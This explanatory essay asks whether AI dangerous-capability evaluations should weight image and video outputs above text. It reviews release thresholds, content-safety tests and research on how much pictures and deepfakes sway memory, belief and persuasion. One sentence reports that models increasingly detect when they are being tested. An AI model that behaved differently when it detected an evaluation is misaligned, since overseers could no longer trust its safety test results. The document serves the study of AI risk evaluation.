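# Should dangerous capability evaluations weigh image and video outputs differently from text?

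## What dangerous capability evaluations test and why modality might matter

Dangerous capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. Developers run them before releasing a model, and often during training and after release. The results help developers decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Many of the tests concern knowledge that a model can deliver in writing, such as how to make a weapon or break into a computer network.

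Models now produce still images, audio and video as well as text, and the form an output takes is called its modality. A fabricated video can make the same false claim as a typed sentence, but whether an evaluator should treat the video as more dangerous is an open question. An evaluator could do so with a modality weight (also called a risk multiplier), a factor that raises or lowers an output's risk score based on its modality.

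### What the tests measure

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues gave an early account of these tests in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). Evaluators already measured bias, toxicity and truthfulness. Shevlane and colleagues wanted to add tests for harm on a very large scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, some of them technical, like exploiting software flaws or helping to build a weapon. Two bear directly on modality: deception, which includes constructing believable but false statements, and persuasion and manipulation, which includes shaping people's beliefs, even towards untrue ones. Their examples of both are mostly verbal (statements, dialogue, social media posts), but neither is limited to words.

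They also separated what a model can do from what it tends to do. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm *assuming* that someone misuses it, meaning that they deliberately use it to cause harm. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to guess how many people will try.

One common design, the uplift study, compares people who have the model with people who don't. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes such a study for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Non-experts draw up attack plans, some with access to the model and some without. Experts grade the plans, and the researchers compare the two groups' grades. The model counts as providing uplift only if the difference is both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

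The same design would also work for testing whether a model helps people deceive others, for example by convincing strangers that an explosion has just hit a government building. Some volunteers would use the model and others only existing tools. The researchers would then show an audience what each group produced and count how many people believe the false claim.

### From a test result to a release threshold

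To act on an evaluation score, a developer needs a release threshold, which is a level of measured capability or risk at which it must add safeguards or withhold the model. A threshold usually works as an if-then rule. For example, if a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer does not release it until certain protections are in place. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of twelve companies' policies by METR, a research organisation that studies AI risk, reports that most of the policies set such thresholds and compare evaluation results with them. If a model crosses one, the developer may have to tighten security around the model or limit its use, and if the safeguards fall short, halt its release or even its development.

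Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish capability thresholds, which state what a model must not be able to do without extra protection, from risk thresholds, which state how much harm, at what likelihood, is too much. US aviation has a risk threshold under which the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can estimate the risk from an AI model nearly that precisely. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

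This matters for modality because a capability score alone does not measure harm. "The model can produce a convincing video of an explosion" and "the model can write a convincing report of an explosion" both describe abilities. To compare their harms, an evaluator needs some account of what effects each output has once it circulates, and a modality weight is a claim about those effects.

Any flaws in the tests also affect the thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies and governments partly rely on capability evaluations for highly consequential release decisions, even though test conditions differ from real use and models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

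### How content-safety tests differ

Developers of image and video models also run content-safety tests, which are easy to confuse with dangerous capability evaluations. A content-safety test measures how often a model produces material that its developer forbids, or how often a filter catches it. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), the safety document for an early video generator, includes both kinds of test. For nudity and suggestive content, OpenAI tested its safeguards on roughly 200 samples that broke its rules. The safeguards stopped 97.59% of them before a video would have reached the user, so about five got through.

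In the same document, OpenAI found no evidence that Sora posed significant risk in cybersecurity, weapons or autonomous action. It named persuasion as the one category where video generation could pose a risk, through impersonation, misinformation or social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or information). That passage gives reasons for these judgements but no measurements. The card reports how well the filters stop nudity to two decimal places, but has no figure for how many people a Sora video could fool.

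The difference between content safety and dangerous capability matters because a fake video of an explosion could pass every content filter and still start a panic. It need not contain blood, nudity or a recognisable face. Conversely, a model could fail a content-safety test badly by producing gory cartoons that deceive nobody.

In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to close part of this gap. They sent 11 image generators 669 requests for images with a harmful *use*, such as forged records and diagrams of dangerous procedures. On average, the generators refused only 2.45% of the requests. Counting refusals is ordinary content-safety work, but the researchers also scored how well each image would serve its harmful purpose. That is closer to a capability evaluation, though the scores only reflect how useful an image looks, and the researchers did not test whether the forgeries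 deceived anyone.

### One false report in three modalities

The explosion in the earlier example could be reported in a sentence ("There has been an explosion at the ministry"), shown in a photograph of smoke rising from the building, or shown in a ten-second video of the blast. Real hoaxes resemble all three versions, so their effects might seem directly comparable.

In April 2013 someone hacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted: "Breaking: Two explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." Major US share indexes fell about 1% within minutes, according to the public broadcaster KQED, and Reuters estimated that the drop briefly erased $136.5 billion from the S&P 500. The post had been retweeted about 4,000 times in 15 minutes when Twitter suspended the account, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013).

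Ten years later, in May 2023, a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter with an apparently AI-generated image, and Michigan Public (2023) reported a brief dip in the stock market. The fact-checking site Snopes relayed a claim that the market had fallen 0.26% four minutes after one prominent user posted the image, but said only that the image may have caused the drop.

The sentence moved the market about four times as much as the photograph, but this is almost no evidence about modality because the two cases differed in other ways. The sentence came from a news agency's own account and said that the president was hurt. The photograph came from accounts with much less authority and was posted with a written claim, so its effect can't be attributed to the picture alone. Software that trades on news text may also have reacted to the 2013 post, in which case part of the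 fall did not depend on anyone believing it.

Video adds a different complication, because a fake clip can leave viewers with a mostly true belief about the main event. In October 2026 a clip circulated that appeared to show a missile blowing apart a Saudia airliner at Riyadh's airport. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Missile Striking Saudia Airliner At Airport In Riyadh* (2026) explains that the footage was fake, but that attacks on the airport really had destroyed a Saudia airliner. Any harm the clip did to people who believed it therefore came from something else, perhaps its false details or its vividness. A month later, Lead Stories' *FAKE PIF Tower Video Does NOT Show Real Damage From Houthi Attack* (2026) examined another clip from Riyadh, of a damaged skyscraper, which two online tools classed as edited or AI-made.

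A fair comparison needs matched content, which means presenting the same information in each modality so that only the modality differs. For the explosion, the sentence, photograph and video would all depict the same building at the same moment, and the same account would post them to similar groups of people. Each group would see only one version.

Even then the match is imperfect. A photograph shows how thick the smoke is and which wing is burning, and the sentence leaves that out. A researcher can add these details to the text, which makes the report odd and wordy, or match only the central claim and accept that the picture carries more information. The study by Zhu and colleagues has a similar problem. Five raters scored 100 pairs of images and plain texts, each pair derived from one request, and rated the images as more supportive of harm in every category. The gaps were largest for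 fabricated evidence and simulated screens. But the researchers did not check that each text held the same information as its image, and a forged certificate typed out as plain text no longer looks like a certificate. Their result supports the idea that visual form matters for forgery, but it is weaker evidence for giving images more weight in general.

### The argument for a modality weight

The argument for weighting image and video outputs more heavily than text is that people remember visual content better, believe it more readily, and share it faster, so the same false or harmful content does more damage as a picture or a film than as a sentence. Each of these three claims sounds plausible, but the conclusion depends on a more specific version of each.

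For memory to matter, people must retain the claim and not just recognise the picture. Someone might recognise the burning building a week later but have no idea which ministry it was, or might remember both the picture and the news that it was fake. The 2013 panic was over within minutes, too quickly for long-term memory to play much part. Memory would matter more if the false report affected how people voted months later.

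For a fake video of a ministry exploding to affect belief more than a sentence making the same claim, it must convince more people when both come from the same source, despite any flaws in the fabrication. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that fakes combining video, audio and text appear easier to detect than text or audio alone, so the video may give viewers a reason for doubt that the sentence does not. Believability, meaning how far people think the event happened, also differs from persuasion, meaning a change in attitude or behaviour. People can be quite sure that the ministry exploded and do nothing about it, whereas the damage comes from those who sell their shares, flee or retaliate.

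The effect of video on sharing is the hardest link in the argument to establish from everyday data. If video posts spread further than text posts, the reason may be that people make videos of more dramatic events. The argument requires that presenting the same report as a video makes it reach more people, or reach them before the correction does. People also share fakes to mock them, so a share doesn't always indicate belief.

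The links also interact. If each viewer is 20% more likely to believe the video than the sentence, but 20% fewer people see it, the video ends up with 4% fewer believers (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96).

The chain covers only harm that works through an audience. Instructions for making a toxin do their damage through the one person who follows them, and sexual images of a real person can hurt that person even when every viewer knows they are fake. The chain also leaves out marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Anyone could have written the 2013 tweet, and the hard part was getting into the account. A convincing ten-second film of an explosion, however, once took skill and money to make. A model might therefore add more danger through video than through text even if audiences remembered, believed and shared both equally.

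### Four possible answers

Evaluators could respond in four ways.

1. Give modality no weight. They score what the content could bring about and ignore its form, so the sentence, the photograph and the video of the same explosion start from the same risk score.
2. Apply one weight to all visual output. Every image or video gets the same factor, say 1.5, whether it shows a false explosion or a diagram of a bomb. This requires a single average figure for how much worse visual content is.
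3. Set a weight for each kind of misuse. False news footage might get one factor and a forged document another, while weapon instructions might keep a factor of 1, which changes nothing. This requires a comparison of text and visual content within each kind.
4. Run separate visual tests with their own thresholds. Evaluators measure directly how many viewers a model's fabricated explosion video deceives and set a limit on that number. No comparison with text is necessary.

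### Reading effects in standard deviation units

Choosing among these requires numbers, but the relevant experiments use different scales. One study has participants rate their belief from 0 to 100, and another from 1 to 7. To compare such results, researchers often convert them into standard deviation (SD) units. They divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation of individual answers, which is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average.

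Suppose people who read the explosion sentence rate their belief at 50 out of 100 on average, and people who watch the video rate theirs at 55. If the standard deviation (SD) is 20 points, the effect is 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 SD. Averages of 4.0 and 4.3 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.2, also give an effect of 0.25 SD. If the answers in the first study had varied less, with a standard deviation of 10, the same five-point difference would be an effect of 0.5 SD.

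An effect of 0.25 SD is modest. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen viewer of the video would believe the report more than a randomly chosen reader of the sentence about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

No fixed rate converts SD units into a modality weight, so an effect of 0.25 SD does not mean 25% more harm. The weight depends on how convinced people have to be before they do any damage. In the first example, about 50% of readers and 60% of viewers rate their belief above 50, which would point to a weight of 1.2. If only those above 90 are sure enough to sell their shares, the figures are about 2.3% of readers and 4.0% of viewers, which would point to a weight of nearly 1.8.

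## Are images and video remembered better than text?

In most laboratory tests, people remember pictures better than words. Psychologists call this the picture superiority effect, and it is the main scientific support for the memory step in the argument for a modality weight. *Revisiting Snodgrass and Vanderwart in photograph form* (Adams, Sherman and Williams, 2024) describes the effect as highly robust and notes that it appears in children, adolescents and older adults.

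However, most of these tests use single objects and single words, whereas a hoax makes a claim, such as that a particular ministry has exploded. When researchers test memory for news stories or invented events, the advantage of visual content is usually much smaller, and people sometimes remember text better.

### The picture superiority effect

In *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, Standing (1973) found that students remembered photographs better than words. Separate groups studied up to 1,000 dictionary words or up to 10,000 photographs, seeing each photograph for five seconds. About two days later, the students looked at pairs of items, one old and one new, and chose the one that seemed more familiar. After correcting for lucky guesses, Standing estimated that out of 1,000 items, students retained about 615 words, 770 ordinary photographs (such as a dog) or 880 striking ones (such as a dog with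 a pipe in its mouth). Students who saw 10,000 ordinary photographs over five days retained about 6,600.

The results followed a power law, *M* = *cS*ⁿ, where *S* is the number of items shown, *M* is the number retained and *c* is a constant. The exponent *n* was 0.97 for striking photographs, 0.93 for ordinary ones and 0.92 for words. Because the exponents are slightly below 1, the share of items retained falls slowly as the set grows. Doubling the number of ordinary photographs multiplies the number retained by about 1.91, and doubling the number of words multiplies it by about 1.89, so the relative advantage of ordinary photographs over words, which was 25% at 1,000 items, hardly changes with the size of the set.

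The advantage of photographs over words was larger when students had to produce the items from memory. After seeing 200 items, they could describe about 52 photographs but write down only about 25 printed words. A group that heard the words recalled about 38. The descriptions averaged six words, for example "Train crossing a trestle", so the students had stored more than a feeling of familiarity and could put what they had seen into words.

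One of the two main explanations of why pictures are remembered better is dual coding, a theory of the psychologist Allan Paivio. According to this theory, someone who sees a photograph of a dog stores both the image and the word "dog", and either can bring the memory back. Someone who only reads "dog" may store only the word. In support, Standing cites Paivio's finding that people learn words best when the words easily call up an image. Standing also tested a mathematician who reported almost no visual imagery. With sets of more than about 100 items, this man remembered pictures roughly as poorly as words. Dual coding would predict that result, though he is only one case.

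The other explanation is distinctiveness. Photographs differ from one another in colour, shape and texture, while printed words look much alike, so a photograph is easier to pick out later. Standing mentions an experiment that deliberately used pictures that were easy to confuse, and people remembered them badly.

Under both explanations, the advantage could shrink for news. A reader can easily picture "There has been an explosion at the ministry", so they may store an image as well as the words. Photographs of smoke above office blocks also look much alike, which may make any one of them harder to remember.

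Standing's recognition test also required students to remember little detail. The new photographs were usually very different from the old ones, so a student who remembered only "a wedding" could often choose correctly. *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images* points out that a short verbal description of each picture might have been enough.

Brady, Konkle and colleagues therefore set a harder test in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details* (2008). Fourteen people saw pictures of 2,500 objects for three seconds each and then had to pick which of two pictures they had seen. They were right 92% of the time when the other picture showed a completely different kind of object, 88% when it showed another object of the same kind, and 87% when it showed the same object in a different state or pose. Guessing would have given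 50%.

People can evidently remember a lot of visual detail. But nobody in this experiment studied words, so it can't show that images are remembered better than text. The conditions also favoured good memory, because the objects came from mostly distinct categories and the researchers told participants to try to remember every detail.

People may remember images even without paying close attention to them. In *High-Fidelity Visual Long-Term Memory within an Unattended Blink of an Eye*, Kuhbandner, Rosas-Corona and Spachtholz (2017) showed people a rapid stream of object pictures with words printed over them and asked them to attend only to the words. In a surprise test, people recognised the pictures well above chance. Someone who scrolls past a fabricated photograph might therefore find it familiar later, even if they never read the caption.

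### From pictures to news

In a recognition test, people see the picture again and say whether they remember it. A voter who saw a false story months ago has to recall its claim without seeing the story again, so Standing's 25% does not justify a modality weight of 1.25.

Short sentences are the closest this older research comes to testing memory for claims. Standing cites a 1967 experiment by Roger Shepard in which people recognised pictures with 98% accuracy, single words with 90% and short sentences with 88%, immediately after seeing them. Pictures were again recognised best, but participants did not have to report what the sentences said.

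Experiments with news stories have often found that adults remember more from print. The psychologists Adrian Furnham and Barrie Gunter studied this pattern, known as the "primacy of print". In one experiment, 80 English adults either read four news stories or heard them on tape. The readers remembered more, whether the questions came in print or on tape and whether people answered in writing or aloud. The tape had no pictures, so the experiment compared print with audio, not video.

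The evidence on television is more mixed. Furnham, De Siena and Gunter (2002), in *Children's and adults' recall of children's news stories*, gave stories from children's television news to 40 adults, 40 thirteen-year-olds and 40 eleven-year-olds, either as broadcast or in print. Adults recalled the same amount from television and print, although earlier research had found that they recalled more from print. The children recalled more from television, regardless of how well they could read. Among the eleven-year-olds, television helped only with information that the pictures repeated, which fits dual coding. The thirteen-year-olds recalled more from television even when the pictures did not repeat the information.

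Education can also change which format people remember best. In an experiment with 41 people, the less educated participants remembered television news best, while the more educated ones remembered newspaper and web versions better than television. Both patterns persisted after a delay.

A single weight for memory would therefore be wrong for many audiences. Fabricated television news might deserve a weight above 1 if children are watching, and 1 or less for educated adults. The right weight also depends on what the footage shows. A video of the ministry exploding shows the event it claims happened, but in a fabricated interview with a politician, the pictures mostly show a face and the damaging claim is in the words.

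### Memory for the source

A false claim does less harm if people remember that it came from an unreliable account. Psychologists distinguish memory for an item from memory for its source, and pictures may improve item memory while weakening source memory.

In *The effect of object processing in content-dependent source memory*, Park, Leal and colleagues (2013) showed 24 people words and pictures on coloured backgrounds and asked them to imagine each object in its background colour. Later, the participants said which items they had seen and on which colour. They missed fewer pictures (8%) than words (12%), but among the items they recognised, they got the colour right less often for pictures (about 72%) than for words (about 78%).

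If news worked the same way, a fabricated photograph would lead more people to remember the claim but misremember where they had seen it. That is far from certain, because the study was small and a background colour is a poor stand-in for a news outlet. The task may also have favoured words, because people had to create their own image of a word's object in the right colour, whereas a picture already supplied an image.

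Whether people remember images and video better than text matters because misinformation often comes with a reason to doubt it, such as an unfamiliar account name or a later correction. If people forget the reason but remember the claim, the claim can become more influential over time, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this might happen with deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered recordings that show real people doing or saying things they did not. None of the 22 studies it reviews tested people again later, so the effect would have gone unnoticed.

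### False memories

Misinformation can also make people "remember" an event that never happened. In *A picture is worth a thousand lies* (2002), Wade, Garry and colleagues showed adults a doctored photograph of themselves as children in a hot-air balloon. None had taken such a ride, but by the end of three interviews half reported at least some memory of it.

In earlier experiments of this type, most of which used false stories and no photographs, about 37% of people formed partial or complete false memories. The higher figure of 50% in Wade and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish that photographs are more powerful than stories, because the experiments involved different events and people, and Wade and colleagues had no group that read about the balloon ride instead.

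Garry and Wade later made that comparison directly and found that text produced more false memories. *Face/Off* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2023) reports that 80% of the people who read a false description of the ride formed a false memory, compared with 50% of those who saw the doctored photograph.

One possible reason is that people judge whether a memory is real partly by how vivid and detailed it feels. Someone who reads about the balloon has to imagine more of the scene, such as the basket and the view, than someone who sees a photograph, and may later mistake these imagined details for memories.

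The same theory can support the opposite prediction, because a doctored video makes an event easier to picture and therefore more familiar. Murphy and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment that fits this prediction. Some people watched a doctored video of a fellow participant cheating at a gambling task, while others only heard that the video existed. Those who watched it were three times as likely to sign a statement that they had witnessed the cheating. This is evidence for the power of video, but the two groups did not receive matched content, because hearing that a video exists conveys less than watching it.

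#### AI-edited photographs and videos

*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2024) tested how AI-made visuals affect memory. Its 200 participants looked at 24 photographs, played Pac-Man for two minutes, and then saw a second set of visuals labelled as enhanced by AI. The second set differed across four groups of 50. One group saw the original photographs again, and another saw a set in which AI had altered 12 of the 24, for example by adding a military vehicle or removing signs of melting ice. The other two groups saw five-second AI-generated videos, one group's made from the originals and the other's from the altered set. Everyone then answered questions about the *original* photographs.

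On the 12 questions about details that AI had altered in the edited sets, the average number of false memories was:

- 2.27 after seeing the original photographs again
- 2.84 after videos made from the originals
- 3.77 after edited photographs
- 4.64 after videos made from edited photographs.

Average confidence in these false memories was 4.5 out of 7 in the first group and 5.4 in the last.

The rise from 2.27 to 3.77 shows that false visual details can distort memory. This comparison can't establish whether they distort it more than text does, because the two groups saw different content in the same modality. Neither group read a sentence such as "a military vehicle stood behind the crowd", which might have distorted memory just as much.

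In the experiment, people who saw videos of the edited photographs had 23% more false memories than people who saw the edited photographs themselves, a difference of about 0.42 SD. The researchers do not list this difference among the statistically significant ones. However, the video group had significantly fewer correct memories and more confidence in its false ones, so video may distort memory somewhat more than still images do.

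#### Comparisons with text

Only an experiment with matched content can separate the effect of format from the effect of content, and few researchers have compared deepfakes with text in this way. Of the 22 studies that Ching and colleagues reviewed, six compared deepfakes with other formats, and only two of those measured memory.

In the study *Face/Off*, Murphy and colleagues asked 436 people about six film remakes each, two of which did not exist, such as a version of *The Matrix* with Will Smith. Everyone read a short description of each remake, and for half of the films they also watched a clip. The clips of the invented remakes were deepfakes. The researchers counted a false memory whenever someone said they had seen an invented remake, seen clips of it or heard of it. This definition should have favoured the deepfakes, since people who had just watched a clip could truthfully say that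 they had seen one. Even so, adding a clip made no significant difference to the rate of false memories for any of the four invented films. The largest increase with a clip was for *Captain Marvel* (75%, against 70% with text alone), while for *The Matrix* the rate was higher with text alone (45%, against 39% with a clip).

*Deepfake false memories* (2022) describes two experiments in which a total of 682 participants read fake news stories. Some saw only the text, some also saw a photograph, and others also saw a deepfake. The deepfakes did not consistently produce more false memories than text alone or text with a photograph.

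Later experiments used deepfakes of Irish politicians. In *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2025), a first-year student used easily available tools to make deepfakes about invented scandals, which the researchers tested on 443 people. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) gives the resulting rates of false memory. A larger study at University College Cork, with more than 2,000 participants, used fabricated interviews about housing. The Journal reports its results in *People who watched deepfakes of Irish politicians formed false memories*.

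The table shows the share of people who formed false memories in the experiments that have a figure for text.

| Invented event | Source of figures | Text | Image or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood balloon ride | Murphy and colleagues, reporting Garry and Wade | 80% | 50% |
| Film remakes (average of four) | Murphy and colleagues | 50% | 49% |
| Politicians' interviews about housing | The Journal | 22% | 23% |
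| Politicians' scandals | Hedrih | 6% | 14%, or 25% with a paid deepfake service |

In the scandal experiment, the higher-quality deepfake, made by a paid service, produced about four times as many false memories as text. If quality explains the difference, better video generators could make video produce more false memories than text even where earlier fakes did not. All the deepfakes in the table predate the generators of 2026. But the experiment split 443 people across several formats, so the groups were fairly small, and Murphy and colleagues concluded that the deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text. The much larger housing study found almost no difference.

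The film results do not rule out a small effect. Only about 110 people saw each version of each invented film, so chance could produce or hide a gap of ten percentage points for a single film. A large effect fits the data less well. If a weight of 1.5 were right for this kind of memory, the clips would have produced false memories in about 74% of people, but they did so in 49%.

These deepfake experiments all come from University College Cork, so they are not fully independent of one another. A study at Pennsylvania State University reached a similar result with still images. In *Effects of Modality of Misinformation and Debunking on Message Credibility*, Jang, Prestby and Pacheco had 317 people read a false news story about a fire in New York's Central Park, either as text alone, with a photograph or with a satellite map. They tested recall immediately and again four to seven days later,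 and found no significant effect of modality. An article debunking the story did make people more likely to remember the correct information. The study used only one story, and the researchers acknowledge that another topic might have produced different results.

Most of these experiments added a picture or video to a text rather than replacing it. They are a reasonable model of the Pentagon hoax, in which the image circulated with a written claim, but they are less informative about a video that spreads on its own. Adding a picture can sometimes strengthen a false memory. In childhood-memory experiments, a false story produced more false memories when it was paired with a genuine photograph than when it was presented alone. A hoaxer could exploit this effect with a real photograph, so it would add little to the marginal risk of releasing an image generator.

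## Do images and video make claims more believable and more persuasive?

People can remember a false report without believing it, so the argument for weighing images and video differently from text also depends on whether they make claims more believable. In the largest direct comparison, people who watched a clip were moderately more confident that its events had happened than people who read a transcript, but their opinions changed only slightly more. Results are less consistent in experiments with false content. People often find video more credible than text, and sometimes find still images more credible too, but an unconvincing deepfake can be no more credible than text.

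### Why seeing might be believing

The usual explanation is the realism heuristic, a mental shortcut that the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar described in 2008. Video looks and sounds like the world, so people trust it much as they trust their own eyes and may not ask who made it. *Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) links this idea to deepfake researchers' habit of mostly measuring how credible a fake seems, and less often what people believe afterwards.

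If the heuristic is a shortcut, it should work best on people who have little reason to think hard. Someone scrolling past footage of an explosion at a ministry in another country may accept it and move on, while someone whose sister works there will phone her before believing the report, whatever form it takes.

A second proposed cause is processing fluency, or how easily people take in information. People tend to treat ease as a sign of truth, and watching a clip may be easier than reading a description of the same scene. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) tested whether fluency affects the credibility of video. In their first experiment, 333 American adults watched a short lesson about viruses, either as recorded or with a faint second copy of the picture drifting over the first. As the theory predicts, the distortion lowered ratings of ease from 87 to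 57 out of 100 and of credibility from 6.2 to 5.8 out of 7.

A later experiment with 365 people fits the theory less well. The researchers replaced the presenter's face and voice with AI-made ones, which lowered credibility from 6.18 to 5.64, or about 0.5 SD, but viewers found the deepfake just as easy to follow as the original. They may have noticed that something was wrong, since 54% of them thought the video had been digitally altered, compared with 14% of those who saw the original. Fluency does not seem to explain why people distrust a poor fake, but it could still help to explain why they believe video more than text, since none of these experiments included a text version.

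The third candidate is "truthiness", psychologists' term for how a photo can make a claim seem truer without providing evidence for it. For example, people are more likely to accept that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches if they see the claim beside a photo of a bowl of the nuts. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015) replicated this effect several times in *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts*.

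In the original experiments, students in New Zealand and Canada saw about 80 celebrity names one at a time, half of them with a photo of the celebrity at work. Some students had about three seconds to decide whether "This famous person is alive" was true, and others judged "This famous person is dead". Photos made students more inclined to answer "true" to both claims, mainly when they did not know the name. The photos seem to have given students material for imagining whichever claim they were judging, and did not act as evidence that the person was alive.

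After setting other factors aside, the researchers found that the presence of a photo accounted for 5% and 19% of the remaining variation in answers in the two celebrity experiments, and 9% in an experiment with trivia claims. The Jury Expert's *The Truthiness of Visual Evidence* (2013) reports that truthiness can last up to two days. However, as the title of Newman and colleagues' paper suggests, the effect depends on the context in which people judge claims, and photos can also make claims seem falser.

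In one of the original truthiness experiments, the researchers replaced the photos with short written descriptions of what they showed, such as the person's sex, hair and occupation. The descriptions increased "true" answers about as much as the photos did, although truthiness is often cited as a special power of pictures. A hoaxer could therefore get a similar benefit by adding harmless detail to the text, such as the ministry's grey façade and the square in front of it. If so, truthiness is a reason to worry about rich detail in any modality, and only a weak reason to give images a higher weight.

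### A comparison with genuine clips

*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments, with a total of 7,609 Americans, that measured believability and persuasion separately. The first used 48 professionally made political advertisements about subjects such as climate change and the minimum wage, and the second used 24 widely viewed YouTube clips about COVID-19.

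For each of three or four messages on different subjects, each participant was randomly assigned to watch the video, read an annotated transcript or receive nothing. The transcript included every word of the audio and described the important visuals, so its content closely matched the video's.

The researchers measured believability by asking participants how sure they were that the events had taken place, for example that Senator Bernie Sanders had "actually said" that public colleges should be free. They measured persuasion by asking how much participants agreed with the message itself, in this case that public colleges should be free. They also asked how likely participants were to share the message with a friend or colleague.

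The table gives the results in SD units. The range in brackets has a 95% probability of containing the true effect, according to the researchers' statistical model.

| Comparison | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Believability, video against text | 0.26 (0.23 to 0.30) | 0.28 (0.23 to 0.33) |
| Attitudes, video against text | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.11) | 0.11 (0.07 to 0.16) |
| Sharing intentions, video against text | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.10) | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.12) |
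| Attitudes, text against no message | 0.07 (0.04 to 0.11) | 0.14 (0.08 to 0.20) |

Video was clearly but modestly more believable than text, and its advantage in changing attitudes was less than half as large. Watching rather than reading made almost no difference to how much people wanted to learn about the subject (0.01 SD in both experiments).

The pattern was very stable across messages. Video's largest advantage on attitudes for any message was smaller than its smallest advantage on believability. The statistical model slightly exaggerates this uniformity because it pulls each message's estimate towards the average. Age, party and political knowledge made no consistent difference either, whereas in the research on memory for news, age and education changed which format worked best.

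All 72 clips were genuine, though, and the researchers recommend repeating the test with misinformation. How much believability matters also depends on the hoax. A viewer can believe that Sanders gave the speech and still oppose free college. But a video of the ministry exploding shows the very event the hoaxer wants people to believe in, so anyone who accepts the footage as real has accepted the false claim. For that kind of hoax, the 0.26 SD effect on believability is a better guide than the 0.08 SD effect on persuasion.

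### A tiny addition or a doubled effect?

The figures for attitudes support two descriptions that sound incompatible. Video added only 0.08 SD to the effect of text in the first experiment and 0.11 SD in the second, which is tiny. But text itself had moved attitudes by only 0.07 and 0.14 SD compared with no message. If *t* is the effect of text and *a* is the amount that video adds, the total effect of video is *t* + *a*, and its ratio to the effect of text is:

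(*t* + *a*) ÷ *t* = 1 + *a* ÷ *t*

This gives (0.07 + 0.08) ÷ 0.07, or about 2.1, for the political advertisements and (0.14 + 0.11) ÷ 0.14, or about 1.8, for the COVID-19 clips. Video was therefore roughly twice as persuasive as text.

Both descriptions can be right, as an example with numbers of people shows. Suppose half of an audience of 1,000 already agrees with a claim and opinions follow a bell curve. Text, with an effect of 0.07 SD, would bring 28 more people into agreement, and video, with an effect of 0.15 SD, would bring in 60. Video would win over about twice as many people as text, but 940 of the 1,000 would still be on the same side as before.

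A modality weight multiplies a risk score, so it corresponds to the ratio of video's effect to text's. This means the smaller of video's two advantages over text can produce the larger weight. On believability, an advantage of 0.26 SD points to a weight of only about 1.2 if text convinces half of its readers, much as in the earlier example of the ministry explosion. On attitudes, an advantage of 0.08 SD points to a weight of about 2. Text convinces many people that something happened but changes few opinions, so even a small additional effect on opinions is large relative to text's.

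An evaluator who uses a weight of 2 for persuasion would therefore have to apply it to text's small effect on attitudes. Using it to multiply a score for how many people believe a false report would greatly overstate what Wittenberg and colleagues found.

The ratio is also much less certain than either of the figures behind it. Pairing the low end of one range with the high end of the other gives a rough idea of how far it could vary:

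- For political advertisements, from 1 + 0.05 ÷ 0.11 ≈ 1.5 to 1 + 0.11 ÷ 0.04 ≈ 3.8.
- For COVID-19 clips, from 1 + 0.07 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 1.4 to 1 + 0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 3.0.

Pairing the ends of two ranges often exaggerates uncertainty, but here it does so only slightly, because both comparisons involve the same transcript readers. If those readers happened to be unusually hard to persuade, the measured effect of text would be too small and the measured advantage of video too large, and both errors would raise the ratio.

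The ratio of video's effect to text's was lower on the other outcomes for which the first experiment had a no-message group. Video raised the perceived importance of a subject by 0.15 SD and text by 0.11 SD, a ratio of about 1.4. Video raised interest in learning more by 0.05 SD and text by 0.04 SD, a ratio of about 1.3, though effects this small make any ratio unreliable.

#### Why a transcript is a weak opponent

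The use of transcripts probably inflates the ratio. Transcripts keep the information constant, as a test of modality requires, but people who want to persuade in writing usually write an article or an opinion piece, not the script of an advertisement with notes on the visuals. Wittenberg and colleagues acknowledge that such writing may be more compelling than their transcripts, in which case their experiments overestimate video's advantage over text.

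Better writing would lower the ratio quickly. If the political advertisements still moved attitudes by 0.15 SD in total, but a good article making the same case moved them by 0.10 SD instead of 0.07, the ratio would fall from 2.1 to 1.5. If the article moved them by 0.15 SD, video would have no advantage. This matters for evaluating AI models because a propagandist would ask a language model for the most persuasive text it could write.

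The experiments may also have understated video's influence, because participants had to watch or read whatever they received, whereas people on social media choose what to look at. If video makes more of them stop scrolling, it could change more opinions in total without being more persuasive to each viewer. That would be an effect on reach, so an evaluator who already counts viewers separately should not count it again in a weight for persuasion.

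The participants were also all able and willing to watch video. In the first experiment, about 42% of those who agreed to take part dropped out or failed the technical checks, which included questions about a test clip. The results may not apply to people who dislike video or usually watch it without sound.

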